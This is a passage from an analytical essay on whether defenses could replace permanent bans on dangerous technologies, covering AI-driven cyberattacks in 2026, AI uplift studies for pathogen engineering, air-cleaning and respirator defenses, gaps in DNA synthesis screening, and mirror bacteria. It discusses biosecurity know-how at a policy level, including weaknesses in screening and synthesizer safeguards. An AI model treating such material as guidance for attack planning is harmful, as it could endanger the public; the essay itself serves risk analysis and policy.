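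Most of this dispute is about whether defenders would have a powerful AI they could trust. A world with a reliable enforcer would already have one, since the enforcer would be such an AI or command one. Buterin's case is much more persuasive in such a world, because a doomsday cult would face defenders with far better technology. However, if a single authority ran both the bans and the defenses, one failure could remove both, which is a good reason to keep some protection under local control.

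### How the balance shifts as both sides invest more

AI could give attackers and defenders more of nearly everything, including drones and searches for software flaws. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) shows that equal growth on both sides often changes the balance between them. A wall along an entire border, for instance, is much more than twice as useful as a wall along half of it, because an invader can walk around the half wall.

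Their clearest example concerns "zero days", software flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender does not. Suppose a program has N flaws, the attacker puts in A units of effort and the defender D units, and each unit finds one flaw on average. Then

expected zero days = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

The first part of the formula is the number of flaws the attacker finds. The rest is the share of all flaws that the defender has missed. For a program with ten flaws and equal effort on both sides, the results are:

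| Effort by each side | Flaws the attacker finds | Share the defender misses | Expected zero days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 80% | 1.6 |
| 5 | 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 8 | 8 | 20% | 1.6 |
| 10 | 10 | 0% | 0 |

When attackers and defenders both put more effort into finding flaws, the attacker benefits at first because the two sides tend to find different ones. As their efforts continue to grow, the defender eventually finds all the flaws and gains the advantage. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling and also find it in a model of ground invasions.

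In the software model, nobody adds new flaws and the two sides search independently. If both sides use similar AI tools and find the same flaws, the defender does better than the table shows. If programmers add flaws faster than the defender can find them, the defender never reaches the bottom row.

The pattern appears whenever four conditions hold: a fully protected point is safe from attack; the defender can fully protect every point with enough investment; the attacker can find gaps when investment is lower; and total damage is close to zero if the damage at each point is. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that missile defense meets these conditions, think defense against drone swarms might, and leave pathogens to future work.

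For pathogens, much depends on what counts as a point of attack. Nobody could prepare a separate vaccine for every germ that someone might design, but the number of rooms where people share air is finite, and a good filter works even if nobody has identified the germ. General protection could therefore reach a stage where further investment favors the defender, while protection against one pathogen at a time might not. Contagion makes defense harder because an outbreak in one unprotected district can spread to others.

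### What a defense must achieve

Protection can replace a ban only if it is in place before the threat arrives. AI might design a better ventilation system in an afternoon, but workers would still need years to install it in the world's buildings. An attacker who needs only a design and a small laboratory could be ready much sooner. A temporary ban could give defenders time to finish the installation, so slow construction is a weak argument for a permanent ban.

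The defense must also cost less than the attack, although directly comparing budgets can mislead. One percent of world GDP is more than a trillion dollars, so the world can far outspend any cult. How fast the defender's costs grow as attacks multiply matters more. A ventilation system costs about the same to run whether it faces one attack or ten. An interceptor that can destroy only one drone must be replaced after each use, and an attacker with cheaper drones could exhaust the supply. The cost ratio matters most between rival states, whose budgets may be similar.

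Protection has to work against attacks that nobody has seen before, because defenders cannot rely on learning from the first attack if it could kill billions. For disease detection, Buterin therefore favors methods that can read unfamiliar genetic sequences as well as known ones. The common PCR test can find only sequences that its designers already know.

A defense can replace a ban only if it protects nearly everyone, partly for moral reasons. If a defense saved 90 percent of humanity and everyone else died, the death toll would be below Bostrom's threshold of 15 percent. But about 800 million people would be dead, probably most of them in poor countries, and few people would call that defense a substitute for a ban.

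Finally, the defense must not also provide the means to attack. During the Cold War, a superpower could protect its ability to retaliate by putting missiles in hardened silos, but Bostrom notes that enough of those missiles would also have threatened the other side with a first strike. Protective research can create a similar problem if it produces knowledge or tools that an attacker could use.

### When destruction keeps its advantage

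Bostrom supports building defenses first but doubts this will always be enough. For some technologies, protection may be much harder to develop than the weapon. For others, destruction may still have the advantage over defense even at "technological maturity", when humanity has nearly all the productive power and control over nature it could ever attain. He suggests that nuclear weapons may be an example. He also warns that targeted measures, such as closer monitoring of laboratories, would cover only some possible threats and might work only temporarily.

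In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, this corresponds to a case where the defender can never protect every point, however much AI or anything else adds to its investment. A permanent ban makes the most sense for such technologies, because waiting for better protection would be pointless.

Bostrom presents this as a possibility but does not show that any particular technology fits the description. It is also hard to know what mature technology would allow. Buterin imagines people uploading their minds into robot bodies and keeping backups on Mars, which would make a biological weapon useless against them. The best evidence for a permanent ban would be a physical or biological limit that keeps the attacker ahead.

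### Cyberattacks in autumn 2026

Cybersecurity is an early test of whether defenders keep pace when both sides have strong AI. The best public evidence comes from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). Earlier in 2026, The Record reported, the agency's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told organizations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of software updates to fix old flaws that AI was uncovering.

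In September, Martin reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates and that no comparable rise in attacks had appeared. At the start of November, major suppliers were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, according to Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026). The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, patched more than a thousand flaws in October. Experts had still not seen a matching rise in attackers' use of such flaws, but Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, warned that one could follow within months.

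Three weeks later, on November 24, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, as Martin reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026). Attackers were combining automated hacking tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. The tools worked faster and searched more thoroughly than human attackers, and they cost little to run, but they were easy to detect, at least for the time being. None of the weaknesses they exploited were new, and the agency said that good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen.

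The "marked rise" is a judgment based largely on incidents that organizations reported, and it doesn't measure the damage. Still, the evidence suggests that defenders kept up in finding flaws but fell behind in fixing them. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, a flaw is harmless once the defender discovers it, but in practice a patch protects only the computers it is installed on. The attackers succeeded mostly against organizations that had neglected basic precautions.

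Attackers can also use tools built for defense. Security professionals built the hacking tools for "red teaming", in which a friendly team attacks a system to find its weak points. Criminals and state-sponsored groups then used one of these tools, Artex, for real attacks.

Defenders may find it harder than attackers to use AI. In September Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argued that defenders could not yet use it as freely, and the agency considered autonomous defensive systems too immature to rely on. One likely reason is that an attacker can tolerate many failed attempts, while a hospital that lets an AI rewrite its live network could bring down its own services.

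In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) judged that AI was highly likely to make attackers faster and more efficient but unlikely to change their goals. On December 1 it published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). It did so because two AI models had solved the UK AI Security Institute's hardest hacking exercise, which contained no planted flaw, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). The NCSC advised organizations to expose fewer systems to the internet and install patches within hours.

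That advice shows why defending software is an imperfect guide to protecting people and cities. A company can write a patch in days, copy it to millions of machines at almost no cost and withdraw it if it fails. A new vaccine needs trials, factories and people willing to take it, and builders have to improve ventilation one building at a time. A company can also restore its data from a backup after an attack, but deaths from an epidemic are permanent. If defenders struggle to keep up when fixes are fast and cheap, they should expect more trouble when fixes are slow.

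In other respects, biology may be easier to defend than software. Programmers add new flaws to software every day, while the human body changes very slowly, so a physical barrier that works now should keep working. Almost anyone can rent a hacking tool, whereas a biological attack still takes laboratory skill. Cyberattacks are also far more frequent, which gives defenders practice but means some will succeed.

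The most widely applicable lesson may be that societies can have a defense and still not use it. In a comment on Buterin's essay, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that societies rarely build protection ahead of time. Even after Covid-19, he wrote, governments had not invested massively in fast defenses against the next pandemic. An enforcer might do better, but it would need the power to build defenses as well as to ban weapons.

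### A checklist for each candidate

A technology does not need a permanent ban if defense against it passes all the tests below. If defense would work but won't be ready in time, a temporary ban may be enough. The case for a permanent ban is strongest when defense fails for a reason that better technology is unlikely to change.

- Will protection be in use around the world before anyone can carry out the attack, allowing for the time it takes to build and install?
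- Can defenders still afford it if attackers multiply their efforts?
- Does it work against versions of the attack that nobody has seen?
- What share of people must it cover, and can it reach that share in poor countries as well as rich ones?
- Can defenders develop and distribute it without giving attackers a new weapon?
- If defense fails any of these tests today, is there a physical or biological reason to think it always will?

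## Engineered pathogens

Advocates of a prohibition list name engineered pathogens more often than any other technology except AI. The Biological Weapons Convention already bans nearly every country from developing biological weapons, but it allows protective research and has no inspectors. A global enforcer could go further and ban everyone, including well-meaning scientists, from creating enhanced pandemic agents, which are pathogens altered so that they could start or worsen a pandemic.

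### Weapons that copy themselves

A contagious pathogen multiplies inside the people it infects, so an attacker has to supply only the first cases, whereas the harm from a bomb depends on how much explosive the attacker has. If each case infects three others, one infection leads to about 3.5 billion new ones in the twentieth round of transmission. Real epidemics slow down earlier, because people avoid each other and survivors become immune, but the attacker's resources still matter very little. Starting with a thousand cases instead of one would put the epidemic only about six rounds ahead.

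A cult with one laboratory could therefore do as much damage as a government, although it could not match a government's army or nuclear arsenal. Contagion also makes pathogens useless for most military purposes, since nobody can aim a pandemic or call it back. That discourages most governments and terrorists, although the Soviet Union ran a large weapons program anyway. It would not discourage the apocalyptic residual. Ordinary criminal law and existing treaties can deal with toxins and diseases that don't spread between people, much as they deal with chemical weapons.

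### Whether AI lowers the skill barrier

So far, the difficulty of engineering pathogens has been a major protection. It takes both published knowledge and tacit knowledge, the practical skill people pick up by working in a laboratory. AI can supply the published knowledge, and several groups have tested whether it can also make up for a lack of practical skill.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review by Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), reports that early tests found little effect from AI. OpenAI tested 100 people and found that GPT-4 gave at most a slight advantage over the internet alone, which could have been due to chance. The think tank RAND found no significant difference between attack plans written with AI and those written without it.

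Newer models have a large effect on computer-based work. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those who could use AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those who had only the internet (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. The AI models often did better alone than when novices used them, so the novices weren't getting the most out of them.

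The main trial of AI assistance with laboratory work is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Between June and August 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that together stood in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models from three leading companies, with the biological safety filters off, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Nobody taught the participants the techniques or told them which materials to use.

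Four people with AI (5.2 percent) and five without it (6.6 percent) completed the three core tasks. Nine successes are too few to rule out a substantial effect, so Hong and colleagues also pooled the results of all the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.62. At 21 of the 22 steps tracked, a larger share of people with AI than without it got that far. Yet both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, and the AI users' opinion of AI fell during the trial.

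A reanalysis published in November 2026 by researchers from RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, weakens this result as evidence that tacit knowledge still protects the world, though many readers had taken it as proof. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examines the notebooks and AI conversations from one of the tasks. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing the right materials, and 12 of them succeeded, so the hands-on success rate would appear to be 21 percent. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used the right materials with the right method, which raises the rate to 41 percent. The others had often chosen wrongly because the AI gave them bad advice. They might have failed at the bench too, so 41 percent is an upper estimate, but wrong advice clearly accounts for some of the failures.

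Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes. Models' scores on written tests have also risen. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures the ability to work out why an experiment has gone wrong, virologists score about 22 percent in their own specialties, and the best model of early 2025 scored 43.8 percent. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives a score of about 61 percent for OpenAI's latest flagship with some safeguards off. Only a new laboratory trial with current models could show how much of this skill at answering questions carries over to doing experiments. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the International AI Safety Report, note that several AI companies already released their 2025 models with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices.

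### Novices or trained people

These trials all tested novices, who may be the wrong group to measure. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* says that the danger depends on whom the tools help most. Richard Moulange, a biosecurity specialist, told Wiblin (2026) that they most help people in the middle, meaning highly skilled individuals, such as biologists with doctorates, and moderately capable groups. Wiblin pictured this as an S-shaped curve of success against skill. People at the bottom fail however much help they get, people at the top don't need help, and a little advice makes the most difference on the steep part between them. The curve also shifts with the difficulty of the task. For a task as hard as making mirror bacteria, perhaps only a state program is close enough to success for AI to matter, while for the crudest chemical attacks novices may gain most.

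Some direct evidence supports this view. Anthropic found in a 2025 written test that biologists with doctorates scored about twice as high on a virus-related task with its Claude Opus 4.5 model as with the internet alone. Published laboratory trials, however, have tested only novices.

Real misuse cases are hard to interpret. In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases in which researchers had used its models for work that could have aided biological weapons, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*. The company banned accounts and tightened its safeguards. But Volz reports in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that it could not tell whether the research was legitimate, because the same inquiry can lead to a vaccine or a weapon. The cases show that trained people bring such work to AI,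 but not that novices are harmless, since a novice's clumsy question may never look serious enough to be reported.

Under Righetti's risk model, both sides could be right at different times. He divides potential attackers into about 150,000 biologists with doctorates and laboratory training, 20 million science and engineering graduates, and 200 million others. His central estimates imply that the biologists account for about 70 percent of today's risk. He then imagines AI that enables another 10 percent of the graduates to build a virus and also helps with planning an attack. Even if that AI doubled the biologists' success rate, the graduates would account for more than 60 percent of a much larger risk, because there are so few biologists.

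The mid-2025 models in the laboratory trial, which Righetti helped to lead, were far below that threshold. When AI crosses it would matter a great deal to an enforcer, because licensing and vetting can cover 150,000 specialists, most of whom work in institutions with biosafety officers, but would not work for 20 million graduates. The enforcer would then have to control materials and machines instead.

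Chan and colleagues add that insiders have authorized access to the laboratory, so they can get around the checks that stop outsiders. States gain proportionally less from AI, but they can combine a modest gain with expert staff and automated laboratories.

### How deadly an engineered pathogen could be

More attackers alone would not bring known viruses up to the threshold for a permanent ban. If AI passed both of Righetti's thresholds and nobody took countermeasures, he would expect 14,000 deaths a year instead of 2,000, and 50,000 if AI also helped people discover new pandemic viruses. The experts and forecasters who reviewed his work gave a median of 8,000 deaths a year where he had 14,000. These tolls are comparable to those of major public health problems, but his range for a single epidemic ends at 10 million deaths, less than a hundredth of Bostrom's threshold.

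The argument for a permanent ban therefore depends on pathogens worse than the known ones. Moulange rejects the common saying that nature is the worst bioterrorist, since engineers routinely make materials stronger than anything in nature. An evolutionary argument that he doesn't mention also gives his view some support. Natural selection favors viruses for spreading, not for killing their hosts, so there is no reason to think that nature has already produced the deadliest possible combination of transmissibility and lethality.

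The best demonstration so far involves bacteriophages, viruses that infect only bacteria. Researchers used an AI model to write complete phage genomes, and 16 of the phages they built worked. According to Moulange, some outperformed natural relatives, and the most unusual differed by about 7 percent from anything known. Chan and colleagues caution that the designs stay close to existing sequences and that novelty does not make an organism dangerous. As of September 2026, no published study had produced a working organism from an AI design for a new human pathogen. An attacker would also have trouble testing whether a new design spreads between people without releasing it. These obstacles make a civilization-ending pathogen difficult to create, but they do not make it biologically impossible.

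### The arithmetic of stopping spread

Whether defense could replace a ban depends mostly on the reproduction number, R, which is R0 adjusted for current immunity and precautions. To bring R below one, defenses must cut transmission by more than

1 − 1/R

where R is the value before the new measures.

| R before measures | Fall in transmission needed to stop growth |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | more than 33% |
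| 3 | more than 67% |
| 6 | more than 83% |
| 12 | more than 92% |
| 18 | more than 94% |

If measures work independently, the shares of transmission they let through multiply. Two measures that each block 60 percent of transmission together let through 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 percent, which is just low enough to bring an R of 6 below 1.

Reducing R to just below 1 is a poor target, though. With 100,000 people already infected, the outbreak would infect another 1.9 million before it died out if R were 0.95, compared with another 150,000 if R were 0.6.

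A defense that fails to bring R below 1 can still save many lives. In the simplest epidemic model, where everyone mixes with everyone, a disease with an R of 6 eventually infects more than 99 percent of people, while one with an R of 1.2 infects about 31 percent. If the disease killed half of those infected, the lower R would save about a third of humanity. But the disease would still kill nearly 16 percent, just above Bostrom's threshold, so a defense against a pathogen that deadly has to stop the spread outright.

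### What the defenses have achieved

Most of the evidence comes from Covid-19 and from experiments in test rooms. Lindsley and colleagues (2021), at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, simulated a meeting with one infected person and measured how many exhaled particles reached the others. Two portable filters cut exposure by up to 65 percent, masks on everyone cut it by up to 72 percent, and filters and masks together cut it by up to 90 percent. If transmission fell in proportion to these maximum reductions, an R of 6 would drop to 2.1 with filters alone and to 0.6 with both. Such a filter costs a few hundred dollars or less, plus electricity and replacement filters.

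Far-UVC light has performed even better in test chambers. This short-wavelength ultraviolet light barely penetrates skin or eyes, so lamps can run while people are in the room. In *Far-UVC (222 nm) efficiently inactivates an airborne pathogen in a room-sized chamber*, Eadie and colleagues (2022) released bacteria continuously and found that five lamps kept the number of live bacteria in the air 98.4 percent lower than without them. Matching that with ventilation would have taken 184 air changes an hour, and ordinary offices get a few. Fixtures have cost from several hundred to a few thousand dollars each, though mass production should make them cheaper. The lamps also create some ozone, which ventilation has to remove.

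Cleaning the air in public buildings prevents only some infections, because people also catch diseases at home, in cars and in close conversation, where the buildings' lamps and filters do little. Shoubridge and colleagues (2025) tested germicidal ultraviolet units in four Australian care homes. Respiratory infections were 9 percent less frequent with the units on, a difference that could be due to chance. *Air Safety to Combat Global Catastrophic Biorisks*, by the advocacy group 1Day Sooner and the think tank Rethink Priorities, estimated that mass deployment of clean-air technology would reduce overall transmission of respiratory diseases by 30 to 75 percent. Even a 75 percent reduction would only lower an R of 6 to 1.5, so the disease would still spread.

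People can wear masks wherever they go. US workplace regulators assume that a well-fitted reusable half-mask respirator lets through at most a tenth of the particles in the air, and that the best powered respirators let through a thousandth. At an assumed $30 each, one reusable respirator for every person on Earth would cost about $250 billion. By comparison, the International Monetary Fund projected in 2022 that Covid-19 would cost the world economy $13.8 trillion by 2024.

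Getting people to wear masks is difficult. *Impact of community masking on COVID-19* (Abaluck et al., 2022) reports a trial with more than 340,000 adults in 600 Bangladeshi villages. Free masks and persistent promotion raised mask-wearing from 13 to 42 percent and reduced confirmed symptomatic infections by about 9 percent. Most of the masks were simple surgical ones, though, and many more people would wear masks against a disease that killed half of those it infected. Even then, everyone would have to take their mask off to eat, and few people would sleep in one.

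Early warning makes an outbreak easier to contain. Karthikeyan and colleagues (2022) sequenced genetic material from sewage in San Diego and found new coronavirus variants up to 14 days before clinics did. If an outbreak doubles every three days, starting the response 14 days earlier means about 25 times fewer cases at that point. But the researchers knew which virus to look for. Finding an unfamiliar one requires sequencing everything in the sample, and most of the cost goes to reading harmless material because a new virus would make up only a minute fraction of it. Early warning would be hardest for a disease that spreads for months before anyone feels ill, because no cluster of patients would alert doctors.

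Vaccines are too slow to be the first line of defense. Moderna had a design for its Covid-19 vaccine within days of seeing the viral genome in January 2020, but regulators did not authorize it until December, even with a US government program to speed up vaccines that cost roughly $18 billion. Barnsley and colleagues (2024) calculated that a vaccine ready in 100 days, the target of the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, would have saved another 8.3 million lives by the end of 2021. But an outbreak that doubled every three days without slowing would grow from one case to more than the world's population in 100 days. If masks and clean air lengthened the doubling time to 20 days, cases would grow only 32-fold in that time, and the vaccine would arrive in time for nearly everyone.

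### Two programs for building protection

Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, combined these measures in *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022). He expected that within a decade tens of thousands of skilled people would have access to the information needed to start a pandemic on their own. He also warned that one attacker could release several pathogens at once in different travel hubs. Defenses that need a separate vaccine or test for each disease would be less effective against such an attack.

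To delay such attacks, Esvelt proposes a treaty like the nuclear test ban, under which countries would stop experiments meant to find out which viruses could cause pandemics. He would also make laboratories liable for catastrophes and screen all orders for synthetic DNA. To detect attacks, he wants sequencing that can pick up anything growing exponentially. The defense aims to eliminate the virus while keeping food, water, power, policing and health care running. Workers in those services would need comfortable respirators that reliably prevent infection, and far-UVC lamps would protect the places where people still had to meet. Equipping essential workers is much easier than protecting everyone all the time, provided the rest of the population can stay at home with enough food.

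A team under Elizabeth Sherwood-Randall published the Belfer Center's *Deterrence by Resilience* in August 2026. Its central idea is that attackers are less likely to try if they doubt that an attack would succeed, spread or bring them any advantage. Its recommendations for the United States include mandatory testing of powerful AI models, nationwide sewage monitoring, and an early-warning fund that pays out automatically in an emergency. The team also recommends a standing ability to trace who made a pathogen, and a reserve of private laboratories and factories that the government could call on, as it already can with civilian airliners.

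Deterrence would do little to stop the apocalyptic residual, and tracing an attack would deter a government much more than a cult. But filters and respirators save lives even if they deter no one, so the Belfer Center's program does not depend on its theory of deterrence. The program's larger limitation for a global enforcer is that it is a national plan. A pathogen that a well-protected United States could contain might still kill hundreds of millions of people elsewhere.

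Moulange ranks the measures in a similar order. He thinks limits on access are useful but insufficient, doubts that safeguards inside AI models will hold in the long term, and thinks developing defenses faster is the most robust option.

### Synthetic DNA as a chokepoint

Until defenses are in place, the best point of control is DNA synthesis, the step that turns a sequence on a computer into a physical molecule. Many legitimate laboratories buy synthetic DNA from commercial suppliers. A supplier can compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences, check the customer's identity, and refuse or investigate suspicious orders. Screening inconveniences honest researchers very little, and it works against someone who can design a pathogen with an excellent AI but still needs a supplier to make the DNA.

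The system has large gaps. Many suppliers screen voluntarily, and some don't screen at all. With the FBI's approval, Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Esvelt tested 38 suppliers by ordering pieces of a historical pandemic virus, and 36 sent the material. The United States government cast doubt on a 2024 screening policy and promised a replacement by August 2025, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration strengthens biosecurity against potential AI threats*. The replacement had not appeared a year after that date.

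AI also makes screening harder because it can design sequences that work like a dangerous one but look different. Wittmann and colleagues (2025), a team led from Microsoft, found that screening software missed many such designs for harmful proteins. After its makers updated it, the software caught about 97 percent of the designs most likely to work. That improvement is encouraging, but the remaining 3 percent matters because one working design could be enough for an attack. The Belfer Center wants the law to require screening by what a sequence does as well as by what it resembles.

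Benchtop synthesizers could remove the chokepoint by letting laboratories make their own DNA, so that no supplier sees the order. An enforcer would then have to control the machines. The Belfer Center proposes that manufacturers verify their customers and build in safeguards that block dangerous sequences, much as some photocopiers block the copying of banknotes. This could work while there are few manufacturers and the machines need their proprietary supplies. It would become harder if machines ran offline with outdated lists of dangerous sequences, if owners learned to disable the safeguards, or if cheap copies appeared. The ingredients of DNA are not physically scarce as fissile material is, so this chokepoint exists only as long as somebody maintains it.

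### A permanent ban or a temporary one

Supporters of a permanent ban can argue that it would deprive honest people of very little. Hospitals, farmers and vaccine makers don't need enhanced pandemic agents, and most research on existing diseases could continue. A small group of virologists would lose mainly experiments that might show which natural viruses are close to becoming dangerous. A ban would also prevent laboratory accidents with these agents, which screening people for bad intentions cannot do.

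Lifting the ban too early would also be a worse mistake than keeping it too long, which would delay some useful research. If the enforcer lifts the ban and someone publishes a working design, no one can take the knowledge back. The protection would then have to hold for as long as civilization does, including during wars and in countries that cannot maintain their ventilation systems.

A ban on engineered pathogens should arguably be temporary. A filter works against any airborne germ, however an attacker redesigns it, and unlike with some other candidates for a ban, there is no clear reason to think that attackers will stay ahead once technology is mature. Enforcement is also likely to become more intrusive over time. As laboratory machines get cheaper and AI makes up for users' lack of skill, an enforcer might have to monitor millions of rooms. A government that relied on such a ban could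 also neglect its defenses.

Today's defenses are far too weak to make a ban unnecessary. The best results come from single rooms, the estimated population-wide effects are too small for a pathogen with an R of 6, and poor countries have the least protection. This supports a ban now but leaves open whether it should be permanent.

Whether the ban should be permanent depends partly on biological facts that are still unknown. If the worst feasible pathogen had an R of 3 and caused symptoms within days, respirators, clean air and early warning would probably be enough. The case for a permanent ban would be stronger if it had an R of 18, spread silently for months, or spread efficiently through insects or other routes that air cleaning does not block. The case would be weaker if virologists could name an important medical advance that depends on making enhanced agents, since without one there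 is little reason to lift the ban even if defenses are good.

The other facts concern how well defenses work outside test rooms, which can be measured with ordinary diseases. Colds, influenza and measles already spread constantly, so nobody would have to release a pathogen to run the test. If these infections nearly disappeared after a country installed its defenses, in homes and poor districts as well as offices, that would be strong evidence that the country could also stop an engineered airborne disease. An enforcer could refuse to review the ban until this result had held worldwide for decades.

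## Mirror bacteria

Mirror bacteria are the clearest current example of a technology the world might ban before it exists. Nobody has made any, and they would be something new, unlike enhanced pandemic agents, which would be altered versions of existing germs. According to Wikipedia's *Mirror-image life*, some of the scientists who want to prevent anyone from creating mirror bacteria used to work toward creating them.

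### Molecular handedness

Many molecules come in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a pair of hands. Both forms have the same atoms joined in the same order, but rotating one never makes it match the other. This is called chirality, or handedness. Life on Earth almost always uses one form of each molecule, including right-handed DNA and left-handed amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of every handed molecule.

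On its own, a mirror cell should work just as an ordinary one does. It would differ in how it interacts with ordinary life, because biological molecules recognize each other by shape. In Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, Katarzyna Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, compares the mismatch to a left glove that won't fit a right hand. IFLScience's *Synthetically made mirror bacteria could pose a huge risk to multicellular life* gives the example of carvone, a molecule that smells of spearmint in one form and of caraway seeds in its mirror image.

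The immune system depends on this kind of fit at several steps. Sensor proteins trigger an immune response when they bind to molecules typical of bacteria. Immune cells then engulf the bacteria, cut their proteins into fragments and display the fragments to other cells, which help start the mass production of antibodies. Many of the sensors would bind poorly to mirror molecules, and the cutting enzymes could hardly bind to mirror proteins. Skin, mucus and stomach acid would still offer some protection, since they don't depend on handedness.

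Natural predators would have similar trouble. A virus that kills bacteria attaches to molecules on the cell's surface and then makes the cell copy the virus's genes, but a mirror cell could not read those genes. An amoeba might swallow a mirror bacterium and fail to digest it. Most antibiotics are also handed and bind to handed targets inside the cell, but a few have no handedness and might still work.

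### The argument of Adamala and colleagues

In December 2024 Adamala and colleagues published "Confronting risks of mirror life" in *Science*. Its 38 authors, who included experts in immunology, ecology and biosecurity, argued against pursuing mirror life at all (Stanford University, 2024). A technical report of about 300 pages came out the same day. In *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*, McCarty and Moorhouse summarize the report's central warning that mirror organisms could quickly spread across the world, fatally infect people and drive vulnerable species to extinction. For that to happen, someone would have to build a mirror bacterium, and it would then have to find food, infect hosts and spread through ecosystems.

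Nobody can build a mirror bacterium yet. Chemists have made some mirror parts, including enzymes that copy mirror genetic material, but they cannot make the most complex structures a cell needs. Biologists have not built even an ordinary cell from scratch. Adamala and colleagues thought the capability was at least a decade away. Jack Szostak, one of their co-authors, told *New Scientist* that it was probably quite some way off. *The story of mirror life* (2025) gives a range of 10 to 50 years, depending on how many of the steps are hard. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein and colleagues, RAND, November 2026) gives 10 to 30 years.

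These ranges are rough. RAND's starts at ten years, as did the *Science* estimate nearly two years earlier, even though AI had advanced since then. If AI made the research ten times as fast, ten to 30 years would become one to three. Laboratory work would probably not speed up that much, but an enforcer could not count on having even ten years.

Many of the sugars and amino acids in nature would have the wrong handedness for a mirror bacterium to use as food. Other nutrients have no handedness, and the technical report concludes that mirror bacteria could grow on those. Their growth rate outside a laboratory is much less certain, because these nutrients may be scarce and ordinary bacteria compete for them.

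Infection is the most disputed stage. A mirror bacterium would be a weak pathogen in one respect, because ordinary pathogens have evolved toxins and other tools that fit their hosts' molecules, and mirror versions mostly would not fit. But James Smith, who directs the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a group concerned with the risks of mirror life, told 80,000 Hours that a mirror bacterium would only have to grow to cause harm. The nearest natural comparison is people born with severe immune deficiencies, who can die of infections that are mild in most others.

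A commenter on *Biological risk from the mirror world*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives less than a 1 percent chance that a mirror copy of a bacterium would threaten people meaningfully more than the original. The body can make antibodies to many unnatural substances, including some plastic-like polymers and chlorinated chemicals. Those antibodies can trigger attacks on a cell's membrane that don't depend much on handedness. Ordinary bacteria also have some mirror amino acids in their walls, and the immune system still kills them.

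This objection is serious, but its examples are weaker than they look. The body usually makes strong antibodies to a small synthetic chemical only when the chemical is attached to an ordinary protein, which immune cells can cut up and display. A mirror bacterium would contain no ordinary proteins. Researchers could narrow the disagreement by exposing immune cells to mirror proteins, which cannot multiply, but these tests would not show how a body responds to a living, growing mirror cell.

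The last stage, spread through ecosystems, depends on whether mirror bacteria would divide faster than they died. If b is the division rate and d the death rate, both per day, then after t days a population of N₀ becomes

N₀ × e^((b − d)t)

Suppose, for illustration, that ordinary bacteria in a lake have a division rate of b = 1 per day and a death rate of d = 1 per day, so viruses and other predators kill them as fast as they multiply. Mirror bacteria in the same lake might have b = 0.2, because they find little food, and d = 0.05, because almost nothing eats them. They would divide only a fifth as fast as the ordinary bacteria, but their numbers would double about every 4.6 days until food ran short. If starvation and sunlight raised their death rate to 0.25, they would die out. Nobody has measured either rate for mirror bacteria, and whether they would multiply or die out could differ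 between a lake, a field and a human body.

Michael Kay, a biochemist at the University of Utah and another co-author, says in IFLScience's *What are mirror bacteria and are they a threat to humanity* that there is not enough information for a definitive estimate of the risk.

### The response in 2025 and 2026

Adamala and colleagues wanted scientists to stop any work aimed at creating mirror bacteria and funders to stop paying for it, according to The Sainsbury Laboratory, a British plant research institute whose scientists advised on the report. Ninety-six biotechnology experts later signed a statement agreeing with the conclusions. The organizers planned meetings for 2025 at the Institut Pasteur in Paris, the University of Manchester and the National University of Singapore.

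In the United States, Arizona State University and the University of Nevada, Reno organized a meeting that drew more than 125 people, according to *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025). Participants concentrated on how governance and safety could keep up with the science, and did not debate whether such work should ever occur. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) records a workshop that began in September 2025 and covered both the uses and the dangers of mirror biology.

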